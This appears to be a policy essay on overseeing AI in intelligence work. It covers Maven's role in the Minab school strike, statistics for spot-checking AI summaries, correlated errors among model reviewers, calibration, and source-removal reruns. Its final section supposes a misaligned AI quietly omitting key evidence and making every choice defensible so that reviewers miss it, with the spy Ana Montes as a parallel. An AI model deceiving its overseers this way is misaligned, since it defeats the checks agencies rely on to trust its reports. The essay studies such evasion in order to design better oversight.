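In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The Pentagon's intelligence collectors had made a similar mistake before the Iraq war, when they declared a source a fabricator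 but did not attach the warning to his report.

The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which focused on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China.

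An old record should not have been enough to approve a strike. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that intelligence officers are expected to check ageing DIA data against newer satellite imagery. The imagery of Minab was reportedly seven years old. An optional procedure called target vetting also checks the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone at Central Command, which runs the war, asked for it.

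Commanders had reason to recheck the target. According to Cohen's sources, the databases carried warnings that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency". The warnings did not identify the building as a school, but comparing a recent satellite picture with an old one would have shown new walls and a separate entrance, and the school had its own website.

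The military lost an analyst's note, and commanders ignored a warning because they were in too much of a hurry. Better databases might have saved the note, but they would not have addressed the commanders' haste.

### What part did Maven play?

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, human reports and other data in one program for planning strikes. It can suggest targets and rank ways of hitting them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits it with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before.

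Anthropic's Claude was one part of the larger Maven system (Defense One, 2026). The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times found that it helps identify points of interest and does not create targets directly. None of these accounts shows that Claude picked the school.

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the compound was a "deliberate target", chosen in advance and probably taken from a list the military had compiled over decades. AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the compound again in the day or two before the strike, but without comparing old and new pictures they had little reason to doubt the record. Albergotti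 adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a simple internet search turned up the school.

That last argument supports building a tool to search for schools, but it does not defend the system in use, which missed this school. The article also appeared weeks before investigators reported, while they were still examining whether AI was to blame.

By October the reporting had changed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Crust News cites another Bloomberg report that the unpublished inquiry blames flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and "an overreliance on AI". Outsiders can't tell what the investigators meant by that phrase. They may have meant that reviewers accepted Maven's suggestions without checking them, or that commanders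 used Maven to approve more targets than their staff could review.

The two accounts are compatible. The old record explains why the military thought the building was a naval facility, and overreliance could explain why nobody caught the mistake. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person made the final decision. That is probably true, but it doesn't rule out overreliance, since a person can make the final decision and still rely too much on a recommendation.

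Maven may also have made such a strike more likely without adding any errors. Suppose that one in 500 entries in the database is a civilian building wrongly listed as military, and that reviewers miss it every time. A campaign that strikes 100 targets on its first day has an 18 percent chance of hitting at least one such building. At 1,000 targets, the chance is 86 percent. The error rate is invented, but CSIS reports the tenfold increase. A slower campaign might still have hit the school a week later, unless the extra time had allowed someone to check.

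Minab does not look like a control incident, because no public evidence suggests that Maven exceeded its instructions. Former officials interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that the AI systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do. If Maven accurately reproduced a false record, an agency that logged only AI errors might not log the strike.

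Maven's accuracy figures are less relevant than they look, because someone who recognised every object in a seven-year-old picture would still have missed a later change. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times.

The Pentagon's records could show how much AI contributed.

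| What to look up | Suggests old data alone | Suggests overreliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
| How the building got onto the first day's list | Planners took it from an existing list | Maven proposed it or moved it up |
| What the last reviewer saw | The same record as before Maven | A recommendation without the warning about its age |
| How long the review took | As long as in earlier campaigns | Much less |
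| How carefully staff checked targets that Maven had not suggested | Equally carelessly | More thoroughly |

The last row matters most, because hurried reviewers may neglect every target, whether a person or Maven suggested it. Investigators could also give reviewers a set of old targets, some of which have since become civilian buildings, and show Maven's recommendations to only half the reviewers. If that half caught fewer of the changes, that would be good evidence of overreliance.

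### From detection to a locked report

The military detected the error quickly. It knew almost at once that it had carried out strikes nearby, but took longer to confirm that they had hit a school. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible.

The Pentagon normally assesses a strike's damage in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the missile hit and damaged its intended target. Analysts finished both for Minab within a week. The DIA usually handles the third, reviewing all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen's sources say nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a notable strike.

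The Pentagon instead gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. The general interviewed service members and submitted a first draft of the report in April. Central Command then kept the draft, and only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed, according to Cohen's sources. Commanders who were still bombing Iran might have learned from the interviews. By the end of the war's first month, the United States and Israel had struck 13,000 targets.

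A US official told Cohen that the case needed an investigator independent of Central Command and of every agency involved in the strike. The official also said Central Command held the report after April because the failures went back years, involved several layers of possible mistakes, and needed further study.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the Pentagon's critics acknowledge, because the DIA runs the database that was wrong and would have been partly reviewing its own work. But the third stage does not assign blame, and one of Cohen's sources said the two reviews could have run side by side, with the general using the DIA's results as evidence. Central Command has the same conflict of interest, since it approved the strike, commissioned the investigation and is now reviewing the findings. The DIA's analysts also had reason to be wary of volunteering, since Hegseth had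 dismissed their director after an unwelcome assessment of an earlier attack on Iran.

The second half is harder to believe because the story kept changing. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In June Trump said the report might be out the next day, according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*. In July the Pentagon told Reuters that the investigation was "ongoing". Bloomberg then reported in October that the report had been all but finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not come out before the elections on 3 November. Complicated causes can justify a long inquiry, but they don't explain holding a nearly finished report until after an election.

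Congress learned little more than the public did. More than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account in July. A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would have restricted three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026), and Mike Rounds, a Republican on both the armed services and intelligence committees, also said Congress had not received enough information.

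Trump first blamed Iran, and in late June he said "I don't think it was us." He later conceded that old intelligence might have led to the strike, but also suggested without evidence that pictures of American missile fragments might be AI-generated. The closest thing to an official admission is Cooper's testimony that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. As of 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

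Human Rights Watch (2026) said in March that the military had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions. In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible. The Pentagon could answer the mission's findings by publishing what it knows about who saw the warnings and why they went ahead.

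### What Central Command has changed

The military changed its practice without waiting for the investigation to be published. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg in September, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information to its checks and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

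These changes match the reported causes fairly well. A check against public sources could have found the school's website, and a fresh look at the target could have revealed the new walls. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst discovers a school through Maven and nobody enters it in MIDB, the next person to consult MIDB will still see the site listed as a naval base, which is roughly what happened with the note from 2019.

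More warnings also help only if people act on them. Suppose Maven screens 1,000 targets, two of which are really civilian buildings. If it flags nine in ten of the civilian buildings and one in 20 of the other targets, reviewers will get about 52 flags, of which only about two will be correct. A staff with enough time could investigate each one, but commanders who bypassed warnings in February because they were in a hurry might also bypass a list that is 96 percent false alarms.

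Central Command has not published a test of the new checks. It could run one on sites with a known history, such as former barracks that are now schools or hospitals, and count how many of them Maven flags. It could also record how often commanders override a flag, and what later turns out to have been in the building. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

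### The Kabul strike of 2021

On 29 August 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, a drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strike team had followed the car for about eight hours, believing it carried a bomb. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the strike "righteous".

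Twelve days after the strike, the *New York Times* published security camera footage and interviews that contradicted the official story. A week later, the head of Central Command called the strike a tragic mistake and took responsibility. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, then reviewed the case and presented his main findings to reporters on 3 November, 66 days after the strike, but his full report remained classified. He found no violation of the law and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child would have been easy to miss. He recommended placing a red team in the strike cell to question the others' interpretation. The Pentagon did not punish anyone.

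The Minab strike is harder to investigate than the Kabul strike. In Kabul, one team made mistakes over a few hours at the end of a war, while the Minab error passed through several agencies over about ten years, and the fighting continues. These differences could explain why the full diagnosis has taken longer, but not why there has been no admission, because in 2021 the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike well before it finished working out the causes.

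The Kabul strike also led to wider reforms. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm, with measures against misidentifying targets. Later that year Congress directed it to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. One of the centre's jobs was to update the no-strike lists, which record protected places such as schools and hospitals.

Hegseth cut the centre heavily soon after he took office in 2025. Wes Bryant, who had led its work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped updates to the no-strike lists. A former Pentagon official blamed the Minab strike on such cuts and on Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. That explanation is plausible but hard to prove. Bryant says the lists were already well known to be out of date when he worked there, and nobody can say whether a full staff would have reviewed the Minab site before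 the war began.

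## Would these mechanisms catch an unreliable AI system?

An unreliable AI system may cite a report that does not exist or miss one that does. Agencies' existing checks catch invented reports fairly well but missed ones poorly, because a reviewer can look up the reports a paper cites but not the ones it leaves out. One advantage of software over analysts is that an agency can make it repeat a judgment with one source removed.

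### What a grader can see

Suppose an AI tool searches an agency's files and drafts this paper about an invented port:

> The northern port will probably reopen to warships by March. Satellite images from 3 and 9 November show dredging at the entrance (report 114). On 12 November a port official with direct access said the work was on schedule (report 131). A strike by dock workers could delay it. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because the images and the official's statement support each other.

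If report 114 does not exist, a grader who looks it up will find out at once. A grader would also notice if the tool had written "will reopen" without giving a likelihood. ICD 203 covers both faults, so ordinary grading should catch them if graders open the cited reports rather than just check that the paper cites some.

Now suppose the files also contain report 122, a letter from the harbour engineer complaining that the port has sold its only dredger, which will leave on 20 November. The search tool forwarded only the 20 reports it ranked highest, and this one came 41st. The paper is clear, cautious and well sourced, so it would deserve a high grade, but its main judgment is probably wrong. ODNI's *ICD 203 Analytic Standards* tells analysts to use all relevant information and address critical gaps. A grader who has only the paper and the reports it cites cannot tell whether the tool did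 so.

Asking the tool would not help much because, according to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), search tools of this kind rarely report their recall, the share of relevant documents they found. An AI agent using one therefore can't determine what the search missed.

Medicine has some of the clearest figures on omissions, because hospitals already use AI to summarise patients' records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 such summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five inventions. In a small test reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), the two most advanced models did not invent or distort anything in 75 answers about cancer research. They still left things out, and different models tended to omit the same information. If this pattern holds for intelligence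 reports, the errors that better models eliminate will mostly be ones that graders could have caught anyway.

Searching is also a weak point. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested seven AI research agents, and the best found 21 percent of the papers that experts had cited on a given topic. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found only 25 percent. An agency's own files are smaller and better indexed than the whole scientific literature, so its tools may do better.

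Irrelevant documents make the task harder. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave leading models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant files and three times with the whole collection. Every model scored 4 to 18 percentage points lower with the whole collection. The exact figures are uncertain because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong. Still, a vendor's demonstration on a tidy set of files will probably overstate how well a tool works on a real collection.

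Lin and colleagues developed a partial remedy for omissions. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes doctors would include in a summary. Their system flags sentences that rank highly but are missing from the AI's summary. In 25 cases, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two doctors considered clinically meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a method that asked a language model to judge importance. Screening a summary cost 3 to 13 cents.

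Intelligence agencies could try the same thing, since their archives contain finished papers and the reports they were based on. But the system would learn what earlier analysts considered important. Before the Iraq war, analysts gave little weight to the source who said that Iraq would never admit to having no weapons, so a system trained on their papers might not have flagged his report either.

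### How many summaries to check

Grading programs review hundreds of papers, while an AI system can produce thousands of summaries a day. An obvious way to handle that volume is to check a random sample against the original documents. If 2 percent of summaries contain a serious error, a sample of 50 has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98^50) of including at least one of them. A sample of 150 raises the chance to about 95 percent. If only 0.1 percent contain a serious error, a 95 percent chance requires about 3,000 checks. At an hour each, those checks would take one person about a year and a half.

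Even at a serious error rate of 0.1 percent, a system that writes 10,000 summaries a day would produce ten serious errors daily.

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who notices only half of them needs about 300 checks, instead of 150, to have a 95 percent chance of catching one at a 2 percent error rate. An agency can measure what share of errors its reviewers notice by planting known errors in some summaries and counting how many they find.

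An agency that finds one bad summary also learns little about how many others there are. If it finds one in a sample of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 11 percent. It needs much larger samples to compare two systems, or to know whether an update has helped, than to find out whether errors occur.

Reviewers can check fewer summaries if they can guess where the errors are. Suppose one summary in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and all the errors come from intercepts in a rare dialect that makes up a tenth of the material. The error rate within that dialect is then 1 percent, so about 300 checks there are as likely to find a serious error as 3,000 spread over everything. Slang, poor scans and handwritten documents are other reasonable places to look. Some random checks are still necessary, because the guess may be wrong.

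Software also tends to repeat its mistakes. Once a reviewer finds that it mistranslates a phrase, the agency can search for every document containing that phrase.

### A second model as reviewer

With so much to check, managers will want to use another AI model as a reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors, and their misses are independent, only 4 percent of errors will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12 percent will (0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). The second reviewer still helps, but three times as many errors get through as the agency would expect from independent reviewers.

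*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models err independently, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in the larger group, against 13 percent for random guessing, and 60 percent of the time in the smaller group, against 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

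The CIA's plan to use several suppliers protects it if one company withdraws, but may not protect it from mistakes their models share. Kim and colleagues found that when a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time. Neither company had publicly stated any connection between the models.

Voting among models does not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes by a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39). The panel was right 72 percent of the time, the same as its best member alone, while independent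 voters of the same quality would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Items that were hard for every model explained only a small part of this gap.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of test questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent. At least one model was right on 98 percent, but the vote did not always select the right answer.

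Most of these tests used older models and short questions, whereas Sánchez's experiment is closer to an analyst's work. The average correlation between the six companies' models was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under a provisional correction. The table applies the measured correlations to the two reviewers who each miss 20 percent. It is only a rough guide, because answering questions differs from reviewing someone else's answers.

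| Correlation between misses | Errors that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.21 (Sánchez, corrected grading) | 7% |
| 0.39 (Kohli) | 10% |
| 0.43 (Sánchez, original grading) | 11% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% |

Models that grade other models' work are also biased toward those that make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger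 Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

An agency that uses AI to check drafts against ICD 203 should therefore test the checker on drafts with planted errors, including some drafts written by a model from the same family as the checker. The checker's agreement with experts is also worth measuring. Lin and colleagues had a small OpenAI model label which facts a medical summary covered, and compared its labels with those of two clinicians. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.45 with one clinician and 0.41 with the other, while the clinicians scored 0.65 with each other.

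Disagreement between models is still useful because it shows people which answers to check. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of Kohli's 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. A person who correctly settled every disagreement would have cut the panel's errors from 280 to 29. But that person would have had to read 681 items, and would have had no disagreement to point them to the remaining 29 errors.

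### Two searches are better than two readers

A second model that receives the same 20 reports about the port is like Team B, which worked from Team A's files. It can criticise the reasoning but will never see the engineer's letter. A separate search, with different software and search terms, has a better chance of finding the letter.

An agency can also use two searches to estimate how many reports both missed. Say there are 100 relevant reports and each search finds 80. If the searches are independent, 64 reports will turn up in both. The agency doesn't know the total, but it can estimate it as 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. Together the searches found 96 reports, so about four are missing.

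If the misses correlate at 0.5, however, 72 reports turn up in both searches, and the same formula gives a total of about 89. The two searches together find 88, so the agency would think it had missed one report when it had missed 12. Similar search tools therefore miss more reports and also make the results look more complete. At least on important questions, it may be worth paying a librarian or subject specialist to run one of the searches by hand.

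### Will people catch the rest?

Agencies say that a person will remain responsible for every judgment. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on this bias in national security decisions, with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had also attended university. Participants had at most ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's. They then received advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier pictures,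 where anyone could check the advice by looking carefully, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

This is encouraging, but military training may not have been the reason. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, getting 77 percent right against the public's 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for this, but people who can't do a task themselves have good reason to accept advice. An analyst reading a machine translation from a language she doesn't know is in the same position.

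The cadets also responded to claims about testing. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when told testing was still going on. That is sensible if the claim is true, but an agency that exaggerates how well it has tested a tool will lead careful officers to trust it more than they should.

Participants always gave their own answer before any advice arrived, so the experiment could not measure what happens when software fails to raise an alarm. An analyst who never receives the engineer's letter faces that situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in settings such as aviation, automation bias has led people to overlook problems that automated systems did not flag. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct the AI's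 mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Opening and reading a cited report also takes effort, so agencies should make each citation open at the exact passage with one click.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examined accidents with Tesla's driving software, passenger aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences, and warned that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Earlier research cited in the West Point study found that people made more of these errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore be least alert when a system's errors have become rare, which is also when spot checks take the most effort.

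Too much distrust is also dangerous. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the West Point study, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. In the aircraft experiment, too, both groups ignored correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. A general warning not to trust AI could make people ignore correct advice even more often.

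Complaints are unlikely to make up for what reviewers miss. The ODNI ombuds uncovered the problems with the 2020 election papers because analysts knew what managers had changed or delayed. When a search tool leaves out a report, nobody knows to complain. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires agencies to tell users how to give feedback on an AI system's performance, but users can only report the faults they notice.

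### Can reviewers rely on the model's confidence?

Reviewers could save time by checking only the answers that a model gives with low confidence. This works if the model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Some of the questions were nearly impossible, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The two best models had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. (Lower is better, and someone who guessed among the four options and always said 25 percent would expect 0.1875.) Five models did worse than that guesser. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so an agency cannot choose a well-calibrated model by looking at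 its accuracy.

Results are less favourable on harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a leading OpenAI model choose 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, although it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to settle.

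An agency could correct that kind of overconfidence with a record of past results, much as Mandel and Barnes adjusted the Canadian analysts' forecasts. Another OpenAI model, tested in Sánchez's experiment, would be harder to correct. When it had only the relevant files, it gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 percent or more, and 83 percent of them were right. The agency could relabel every answer "83 percent", which would be accurate on average but would not tell a reviewer which answers to check. An Anthropic model varied its confidence more and was close to calibrated.

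With the whole collection of files, the six companies' models stated a confidence of 80 percent or more for 72 percent of their wrong answers. Under the corrected grading, the figure was about half. Either way, reviewers who checked only low-confidence answers would have missed many errors.

### Rerunning the Iraq judgment without Curveball

An agency can remove a source and ask a model the same question again, as if the model had never read that source, provided it has kept the same version of the model, the request and the documents the model used. This would not work with an analyst, who cannot forget a false report after reading it.

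The Iraq file shows what this could reveal. It contained about 100 reports from Curveball and one each from three other people. Suppose an AI system had estimated the chance that the mobile weapons plants existed. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Reports removed from the file | Chance that Iraq has mobile plants |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Any one of Curveball's | 90% |
| The known fabricator's | 89% |
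| Those of all three other sources | 85% |
| All of Curveball's | 40% |

The judgment depends on Curveball, as removing all of his reports at once shows. If they were removed one at a time, the judgment would look very secure because 99 others would still support it. A reader of this table would not have accepted the phrase "multiple sensitive sources".

The result also lets the agency ask how likely Curveball was to tell the same story if the plants were not real. Going from 40 to 90 percent multiplies the odds by 13.5. Even if he was certain to describe real plants, that jump is justified only if the chance of his inventing them was less than about 7 percent. Nobody who knew about the foreign services' warnings could have been that sure of him.

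The agency could also have rerun the chemical weapons judgment without Curveball's reporting. He had reported on biological weapons, so leaving him out should have made little difference. If confidence in the chemical stockpile had fallen anyway, the agency would have learned before the war that its chemical weapons judgment depended partly on its biological weapons judgment.

Tests of this kind have some experimental support. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) used 80 pairs of summaries, where one summary in each pair included a certain fact and the other left it out. They deleted the fact from the source document and measured how much this lowered the probability a model assigned to each summary. The drop was usually larger for the summary that contained the fact. The test scored between 0.73 and 0.79 at telling the two kinds of summary apart with four models,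 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting an unrelated passage instead gave a score of about 0.5.

The test's results also depended on wording. A version that replaced the fact instead of deleting it scored only about 0.6 when the researchers allowed for the effect of rephrasing the source without changing its meaning. An agency should therefore repeat each rerun with the remaining reports reworded or reordered. It should also repeat the original run, since a model may give different answers to the same request. If single answers typically vary by 10 percentage points, the average of 25 runs will typically be within about 2 points of the model's long-run average.

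A test that removes one source at a time will miss some dependence. If two fabricators tell the same story, removing either of them may change little because the other still supports it, so the agency has to remove both together. Four sources give 15 possible combinations to remove and ten give 1,023, which is tedious for a person but feasible for software.

A current model couldn't replay the Iraq judgment without hindsight bias, because its training data almost certainly includes reports that Curveball lied. But for a more recent event, an agency that has kept a model whose training ended beforehand can use it to replay the judgment without that bias, which human reviewers can't do even when they try to be fair.

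### What agencies would have to keep

A rerun needs the same model, the exact request and the documents as they were at the time. ICD 505 partly meets this need by requiring agencies to make their AI systems auditable, list their models in a registry and, as far as practicable, keep data traceable from input to output. The U.S. Code also calls for rules on how to audit models and which documents auditors should receive, and for guidelines on tracking what else is affected when an agency retrains or retires a model. The Cipher Brief piece on tradecraft argues that the analytic standards themselves should cover the data a model used, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model.

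A registry entry records that a model existed but does not preserve it. If the supplier withdraws the model, or someone overwrites the database, the agency cannot reproduce the judgment it recorded. Contracts should therefore let agencies keep old versions for as long as they keep the papers written with those versions.

Logs would also help inquiries such as the WMD Commission's, which had to rely on conflicting memories of who had warned whom about Curveball. A log would show whether the documents a model retrieved included a warning, but not what one official told another in conversation.

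Even with complete logs, rerunning an analysis can't show whether its sources were accurate. Rerunning Maven with the old record of the Minab school would have given the same wrong description of the building, and catching the error required someone to look at a new picture. Similarly, rerunning an analysis without Curveball's reports can show that a judgment depends on him, but it can't show that he is lying, and some correct judgments depend on a single honest source. Agencies should use reruns to decide which sources to investigate, and score the judgments later, once the facts are known.

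Compartments are probably the hardest obstacle. To remove all of Curveball's reporting, a reviewer must know which reports came from him, and agencies described the same source in different ways before the war. ICD 505 may make this harder. Under it, if an AI system could reveal the classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of that data, although staff may assign a different level. A model that reads from many compartments could therefore produce papers that very few reviewers are allowed to see.

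A small audit team with access to every compartment could do the reruns for everyone else. Each source would have one code number across all agencies, and only the team would know whose it was. The team could tell the analysts who wrote an estimate that removing source 17 lowers their main judgment from 90 to 40 percent. The analysts would know to check source 17 without learning the source's name.

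## Would they catch a misaligned AI system?

In the example of the northern port, the search tool left out the harbour engineer's letter because it ranked the letter too low. A misaligned system might find the letter, recognise its importance and leave it out to serve some aim of its own. The finished paper and its grade would be the same in both cases.

Grading, coordination and spot checks all rely on authors making their mistakes in good faith. Honest mistakes aren't placed to avoid review, so a reviewer who samples at random or checks the hardest parts of the work will find some of them. A system trying to pass review could make each choice defensible and distort only things that reviewers rarely check. The closest human equivalent is a spy working as an analyst.

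### Ana Montes

Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years at the agency. The fullest official account of how she did it is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), which the government has released with heavy redactions.

In 1984 she was a paralegal at the Justice Department and a graduate student, angry about American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. A fellow student introduced her to a Cuban intelligence official, and she agreed to help. She travelled secretly to Cuba in March 1985 and joined the DIA that September. She spied out of conviction and received little money, so she had none of the unexplained wealth that security officers look for.

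The agency checked her repeatedly.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Background investigation, 1986 | Raised doubts about her honesty, partly because she had claimed a degree she did not yet have. Officials took no formal action. |
| Supervisors' yearly certifications | No security problems to report |
| Reinvestigation, 1991 | She admitted to a false statement on her job application. A reviewer noted a tendency to "twist the truth", but the agency renewed her access. |
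| Polygraph | She passed |
| Interview after a colleague reported her, 1996 | The investigator could not substantiate the colleague's suspicions |
| Reinvestigation, 1996–97 | No concerns |

Her work was received even better. Managers gave her the hard assignments, and George Tenet, then deputy director of central intelligence, presented her with one of the profession's highest awards. In November 2000 the National Intelligence Council accepted her for a research fellowship. Some analysts outside the Pentagon thought less of her and found her unyielding about Latin America, though many honest analysts are too.

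Montes told investigators she had tried hard not to say or write anything she could not support with the available intelligence. She believed the agency monitored its computers, so she searched only for subjects she could justify as part of her job. She memorised secrets instead of carrying documents out of the building. Reviewers checking her sources and computer searches would have found supported claims and an analyst reading about her own region.

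She also studied the security checks. In 1992 she used the Privacy Act to request her own security file, and the agency released all the investigative material to her. She photographed the reports and passed them to the Cubans.

### What exposed her

A colleague came close to catching Montes in 1996. That February, Cuban fighters had shot down two planes belonging to an exile group. The day before, Montes had arranged a meeting between US officials and representatives of a think tank that had just sent retired American officers to Cuba. The colleague thought Cuban intelligence had orchestrated the events and that Montes was involved. An investigator from the agency interviewed her in November. At first she took the interview for a routine reinvestigation, and when she realised it concerned the planes, she relaxed and answered every question satisfactorily. Other witnesses confirmed her account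 of the meeting.

By 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent inside the government. It had a few clues about the person's travel and access, and at first it believed the spy probably worked for the CIA. One attempt to trace the travel failed because an air command routinely destroyed its records after six months. When the DIA's investigators learned of the clues in September 2000, they matched them to Montes, using her travel vouchers among other things. According to the DIA's comments on the DoD Office of Inspector General's draft, they made the match the same day, but the FBI rejected her as a suspect and changed its mind only after several contentious meetings. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001.

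Nothing in the declassified text suggests that anyone caught her by reading her analysis. One counterintelligence official told the reviewers that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky."

### Had she slanted her papers?

After Montes's arrest, officials had to decide whether they could still trust her work. A senior DIA official told The Washington Times (2003) that reviewers were examining every product she had helped write for signs of slant. Montes said there was none. Michelle Van Cleave, who headed US counterintelligence when her office completed the damage assessment, testified to the U.S. House of Representatives in 2012 that Montes had influenced estimates in conversations with colleagues. Reviewers would find little written record of that kind of influence.

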